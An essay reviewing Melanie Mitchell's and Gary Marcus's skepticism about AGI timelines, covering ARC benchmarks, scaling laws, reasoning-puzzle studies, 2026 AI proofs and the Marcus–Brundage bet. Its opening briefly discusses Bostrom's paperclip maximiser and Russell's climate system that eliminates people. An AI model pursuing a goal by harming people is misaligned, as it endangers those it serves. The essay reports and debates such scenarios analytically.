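Mitchell also sees the fourth fallacy in a well-known argument about the dangers of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. A superintelligent machine might therefore want only to make paperclips, and use up the Earth's resources doing so. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating people. Mitchell objects that in both scenarios the machine is far more intelligent than people yet lacks basic common sense. In people, intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and an understanding of the world. She sees no evidence in psychology or neuroscience that "pure rationality" can exist apart from them.

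Bostrom could accept all of this about people, because his claim is about which minds are possible. A mind can also understand what someone wants without wanting it too. A fraudster knows that his victims want to keep their money, and Russell's machine could likewise understand that people don't want to die but have no goal that gives this any weight. Mitchell's objection is more effective against stories in which a brilliant machine misreads its instructions. Bostrom's claim is also not about when such a machine will exist.

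Identifying the four fallacies doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 because a computer won at Go is reasoning badly, but AGI could still arrive by 2030 for other reasons. In 2021 Mitchell said it was open to debate whether larger networks and more data would be enough for machines to understand. Arguing that AGI is distant requires evidence about what machines can and can't do.

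### Tests for shortcuts

According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell regards AI as another "alien intelligence", like babies and animals, and thinks researchers should adapt the tests psychologists use to study them. As a cautionary example, she cites a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people watching it.

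One way to catch such tricks is to change a question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Researchers at Apple took simple arithmetic problems and added irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse.

Much of Mitchell's own work uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argue that shortcuts are harder to find in ARC than in earlier tests, partly because the solver must produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list. Chollet also designed the 1,000 puzzles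 by hand, so they lack the regularities that a puzzle-generating program can leave behind.

Mitchell's group then built ConceptARC, which has 480 puzzles, 30 on each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) explains that the puzzles vary each concept systematically, so a program that fails on many of the variations has probably not grasped the concept.

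In a 2025 study by the same group, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues gave ConceptARC to three leading models of the time. They presented the puzzles both as images and as text in which a number stood for each colour. For every puzzle, a model had to give the answer and state its rule in words, and the team judged whether the rule used the intended concept. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude got the right answer by luck, using a rule that took the rarest colour numbers, put them in ascending order and returned the second.

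The results below are for models that could also run computer code. The people saw only images.

| Solver | Correct answers, text | Correct answers, images | Share of correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% (text) |
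| People | not tested | 73.0% | about 7% (images) |

On text versions of the puzzles, o3 slightly outscored people but was much more likely than they were to reach a correct answer by a rule the designers hadn't intended, so accuracy alone would overstate its grasp of the concepts. On image versions, accuracy would understate that grasp, because o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but solved only 29%.

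The comparison with people is less secure than the table suggests. People who had to work from numbers might have taken shortcuts too, but nobody has tested this. The team also could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. And most of o3's correct answers on text did use the intended concept.

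### ARC-AGI in 2026

Newer models have done far better on the harder versions of ARC. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, was supposed to be harder still. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) found that people could solve every environment in the benchmark. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is the fair comparison, although many outlets, including TNW, had used Astra's near-perfect score from a more generous set-up that preserved its reasoning.

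In that more generous set-up, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles.

These results cast some doubt on a claim Mitchell made in March 2026. She told Riley that dealing with novelty takes "world models", meaning internal models of how things work, and that she didn't think LLMs had that capacity yet. Six months later Astra was writing notes on unfamiliar games in its own algebraic shorthand, recording where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. These notes look a lot like a world model, at least of a small game. Memorised answers are a poor explanation for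 the results, because the model had to discover the rules by playing.

Beger and colleagues sorted the earlier models' rules into intended and unintended ones. ARC Prize did not do this for Astra's rules, so Mitchell could fairly ask for that test. ARC Prize's organisers don't call the result AGI. Their games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Benchmarks and jobs

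Mitchell wrote in The Yale Review that benchmark performance "rarely predicts" what an AI system can do in the real world. A model may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Even when the questions are new, benchmarks test separate tasks, whereas most jobs require seeing how the tasks fit together and adapting when things change.

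Epoch AI compared models' benchmark scores directly with their performance on its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but when staff graded their work by hand against the standard for employees, Hong found that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

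This supports Mitchell, with some qualifications. Epoch is a single employer, and its research is unlike most office work. Fable's average of about 82% is also high enough to be useful, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so "rarely predicts" is probably too strong.

### Her view of timelines

Mitchell still gives no date for human-level AI. She told Riley she was surprised by how fast AI had taken off. She also said people disagree about timelines, and about whether scaling is enough, because so much is uncertain. She doubts that human intelligence is very general, and thinks our generality comes more from living among other people than from our individual minds. If so, "human-level" is a vaguer target than most forecasters assume.

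She remains critical of people who do give dates. In her Yale Review essay, she recalls that Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. She also quotes Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as saying in January 2026 that models might be 6 to 12 months away from doing everything software engineers do. The 12 months end next month. Taken literally, the forecast looks likely to be wrong, since OpenAI's agents still fail at many tasks that take a few hours.

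Mitchell also cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study the social effects of technology. They argue that nobody can simulate messy real work accurately enough to forecast whether AI will automate a particular job. If they are right, forecasts that a job is safe for decades are no better founded than Amodei's.

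## Gary Marcus: why scaling is not enough

Mitchell left open whether larger networks and more data would be enough for machines to understand. Marcus thinks they won't be. His case against pure scaling, parts of which go back to the 1990s, comes down to this:

1. Neural networks generalise well near the examples they trained on, but not reliably beyond them.
2. General intelligence needs rules that work for any value of a variable, and stable internal models of the world.
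3. More data and computation widen the range of familiar cases, but do not supply such rules or models.
4. So scaling alone will not produce AGI.

### The network that copied even numbers

Marcus's classic example of the limit on generalisation is a small experiment described in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In an interview with Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, he dates the work to 1998. He trained the networks of the day, which had one layer of units between input and output, to copy binary numbers that were all even and so ended in 0. The networks could copy some even numbers outside the training set, but they failed systematically on odd ones.

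Suppose the numbers have four digits. The network trains on 0010, 0110, 1010 and so on, and then gets 1111. A person answers 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110. After each training example, the learning rule changes the strength of the connection from unit *i* to unit *j* by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\delta_j\,x_i$$

where *x* is the activity of the sending unit, *δ* is the error signal at the receiving unit and *η* sets the size of the step. The last input digit is always 0, so *x* is zero and the connections leaving that unit never change. Meanwhile the output unit for the last digit learns to stay off, because off has always been the right answer. Nothing the network learns about the other digits helps, since each digit has its own connections.

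The person has learned the rule "return the input unchanged", which Marcus calls an operation over a variable, while the network has only approximated the function near its training examples.

The training numbers, though, fit the rules "copy the number" and "copy the number but end in 0" equally well. A network that applied the same connections to every digit would also get the odd numbers right, so the failure comes from one network design and not from neural networks in general. Marcus could reply that sharing the connections builds the variable in by hand, which is roughly what he recommends.

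The general problem is now called distribution shift, which means that the cases a system is used on differ from those it was trained on. It is harder to identify in an LLM, because the training text covers so much that almost any question resembles something in it. If a model solves a new problem, a skeptic can always decide afterwards that the problem wasn't far from the training data. Testing Marcus's claim requires a measure of that distance fixed in advance, and he hasn't supplied one.

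### What a scaling law predicts

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data and its difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. He wanted to supplement deep learning rather than abandon it. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he criticized the industry's plan to rely on scaling, which was based largely on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI.

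Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. With enough data and computation to match, loss fell smoothly as the number of parameters *N* rose:

$$L \propto N^{-0.076}$$

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold multiplies its loss by 10 to the power of −0.076, a cut of about 16%. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the right next word a probability of about 5%. A model ten times larger would have a loss of 2.52 and typically give the right word a probability of about 8%.

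Neither side can use this curve to measure general intelligence. As Marcus recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he objected in 2022 that predicting words is not comprehension, and that the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding. The slow fall in loss also doesn't show that abilities improve slowly, because a small drop in the average might come from better guesses at punctuation or from getting the last line of a long calculation right, and the formula doesn't distinguish them. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss also fell on kinds of text the model hadn't trained on, but that is a much milder shift than going from even numbers to odd ones.

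By February 2025 Marcus thought pure scaling had failed. Elon Musk's company xAI had used 15 times as much computation for Grok 3 as for Grok 2, yet when Marcus tried Grok 3, it described an earthquake in Montana that never happened. Companies were already turning to models that spend longer reasoning before they answer. Marcus expected this to work in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but not in the open-ended real world. Later that year, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he wrote that the field was finally beginning to agree with him.

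Marcus was right that nobody had reached AGI by pure scaling. But the companies had stopped relying on scaling alone, so his claim is now little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Large networks that also use reinforcement learning, code and proof checkers might still reach it soon.

### Apple's puzzles

Marcus's argument therefore holds only if the old weakness persists in models that reason at length. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (2025), he cited an Apple study as confirmation that it does.

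*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023. On small puzzles, models without extended reasoning did at least as well as those with it. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but both kinds of model failed completely on large ones. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to reason less, although they could have continued, and giving them the algorithm barely helped.

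Critics pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and Apple had counted them as failures. They also pointed out that a model that can't list thousands of moves without a mistake may still be able to write a short program that produces them. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus points out that the most widely shared critique was an AI-generated joke full of errors. That critique was still right about the impossible puzzles.

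Later tests partly supported each side. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models still stumbled at around eight disks when they could work in small steps, but solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when given only solvable puzzles. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake by splitting the task into single moves and having several copies of a model vote on each one. So models working alone do have this weakness, but engineers can sometimes get round it with fairly simple software.

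Marcus prefers a result from Tufts University. A hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded on 95% of attempts at a three-block version of the puzzle, against 34% for the best purely neural robot model. It also succeeded on 78% of attempts at a four-block version it had not been trained on, where the neural models failed every time. He concedes that the hybrid was purpose-built for this kind of problem.

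### The proofs of 2026

In October 2025 Marcus counted an exaggerated OpenAI claim about mathematics among the signs that AGI was not close. Seven months later an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements resembling square grids were about the best possible, but the model found a better one.

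Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026) and relayed reservations from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Most people who worked on the problem had tried to prove the conjecture, so few had looked hard for a counterexample. Mathematicians also had to extract the proof from a long transcript. But Newport acknowledged that the model had produced the result without the elaborate supporting software that most such tools need.

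In October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model's success wasn't confined to the kind of search that had settled the unit distance problem. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus said OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell whether the system was a legitimate step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no wider application.

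The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to produce a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed that every step was valid, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it doesn't mean AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months. The system also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built, and medicine and business have nothing like it. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997.

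That comparison undersells Claude, which can do much besides mathematics. His point about checking is stronger, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of AI, draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky says he expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

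Some things are much harder to test, though. Lean can check a step in a proof cheaply and definitively, but testing a new way of training a model requires experiments that take time and money.

### Whose theory the proofs support

Marcus has long recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. He counts AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes, as an example. A neural network that writes proofs for the proof-checking software Lean to check seems to be another.

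The best reply comes from a 2026 essay, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, which defends connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can account for thinking without built-in symbolic rules. The essay argues that people are not naturally good at formal logic. They learn it with effort, and write equations down because they can't keep them straight in their heads. On this view, a network that uses Lean is doing the same, and Lean is no more the part that thinks than a mathematician's notebook is. In 2024 DeepMind's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which reasoned in Lean and needed people to translate the problems into it, reached silver-medal standard. A year later a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold.

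The proofs are mixed evidence for Marcus's views. The unit distance result came from a general-purpose language model, and symbolic tools do not seem to have supplied the idea. But nobody could have trusted 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis without a proof checker, so Marcus's practical advice to combine networks with symbolic tools looks good. His older claim that the thinking itself requires operations over variables has much less support, because a network can use a proof checker like Lean without any built-in machinery for such operations.

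This argument risks being true only by definition. If any network that can run a program counts as neurosymbolic, then most leading AI systems already are, and the label no longer implies that AGI is far away.

### Investors and benchmarks

Marcus blames optimism partly on money. *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes investors as betting that one company will build AGI, so executives have reason to say it is near. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus notes that Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and that Musk now says it will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Journalists mostly repeat such forecasts without checking the forecaster's record. Marcus also thinks venture capital has starved other approaches of funds,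 which would make LLMs look like the only route.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a second explanation in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that people mistake benchmark scores for flexibility. They cite a study in which LLMs often matched people's ratings of how reliable news sources were. When the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, but the models gave confident answers. A benchmark that scored only the ratings would not detect this difference.

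Incentives are a reason to check a forecast, but they don't show it is wrong. Marcus has incentives too, since he sells subscriptions to a skeptical newsletter.

Marcus also makes a separate financial argument. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), published on 13 November, he argued that AI companies train similar models on similar data, so none can keep a technical lead, and that this leads to price wars rather than profits. He had told readers in February 2025 to expect a major correction, possibly soon, and he admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. On 16 November, in *Game over, man* (2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped.

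Anthropic was due to go public that same week. Marcus had already said the company would be lucky to be worth $1.5 trillion, and he warned that selling its shares during an apparent crash wouldn't be easy. The sale went ahead, and by 22 November he was noting that the Riemann proof had barely moved Anthropic's stock. He may still be right about profits, which the share sale did not test.

Even if Marcus is right about the finances of AI companies, that would be little evidence of what their models can do. Anadolu Ajansı reports in *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* (2026) that in December Marcus compared the AI business to airlines, because competition keeps margins thin. But airlines' planes fly even when the companies lose money. A crash in the AI market could delay AGI by cutting spending on computing or, as Marcus hopes, free money for other approaches.

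### The bets

Marcus has said in advance what would count against him. After Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI did not exist by 2029, Marcus (2022) offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. To count as AGI, a system would have to pass at least three of five tests: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk never took the bet, and Marcus says Musk has since ignored two offers of $1 million on newer predictions.

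Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

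The judges have given no ruling. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that the number of tasks solved was still "approximately zero", but Taylor thought in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps pass the novel-reading task by the end of 2025. The statuses below are estimates from public evidence in late 2026.

| Task | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Unclear | Nothing decisive |
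| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met | Taylor's tentative judgement, on models that are now a year old |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no invented facts | Unclear | Nothing decisive |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Close | GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, though its games are simple |
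| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Unclear | Nothing decisive |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not shown | OpenAI's agents still fail about half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Not shown | No accepted example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not shown | No accepted example |
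| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed | Leech and colleagues describe at least three of OpenAI's October results as "Fields Medal level", but they are in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably within reach | Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's October results; the bet requires 20 out of 20 papers |

Marcus's count of zero applies a stricter standard than the bet does. The bet requires only that a task be technically feasible at modest cost, suggested as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it.

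The list also favours Marcus. Brundage loses if AI fails at any three tasks, and three of them, the books, screenplays and scientific discoveries, are beyond nearly everyone. An AI could do the other seven and strike most people as human-level, and Brundage would still lose. The 2022 offer is a better test of ordinary ability and looks riskier for Marcus. If judges accepted the novels and the proofs, he would be one test away from losing, with three years left.

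Early in 2026 Marcus conceded that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was "genuinely impressive", but said it still made plenty of mistakes and was obviously not AGI. In December he told an audience in Dubai that his number one prediction for 2027 was that AGI would not arrive.
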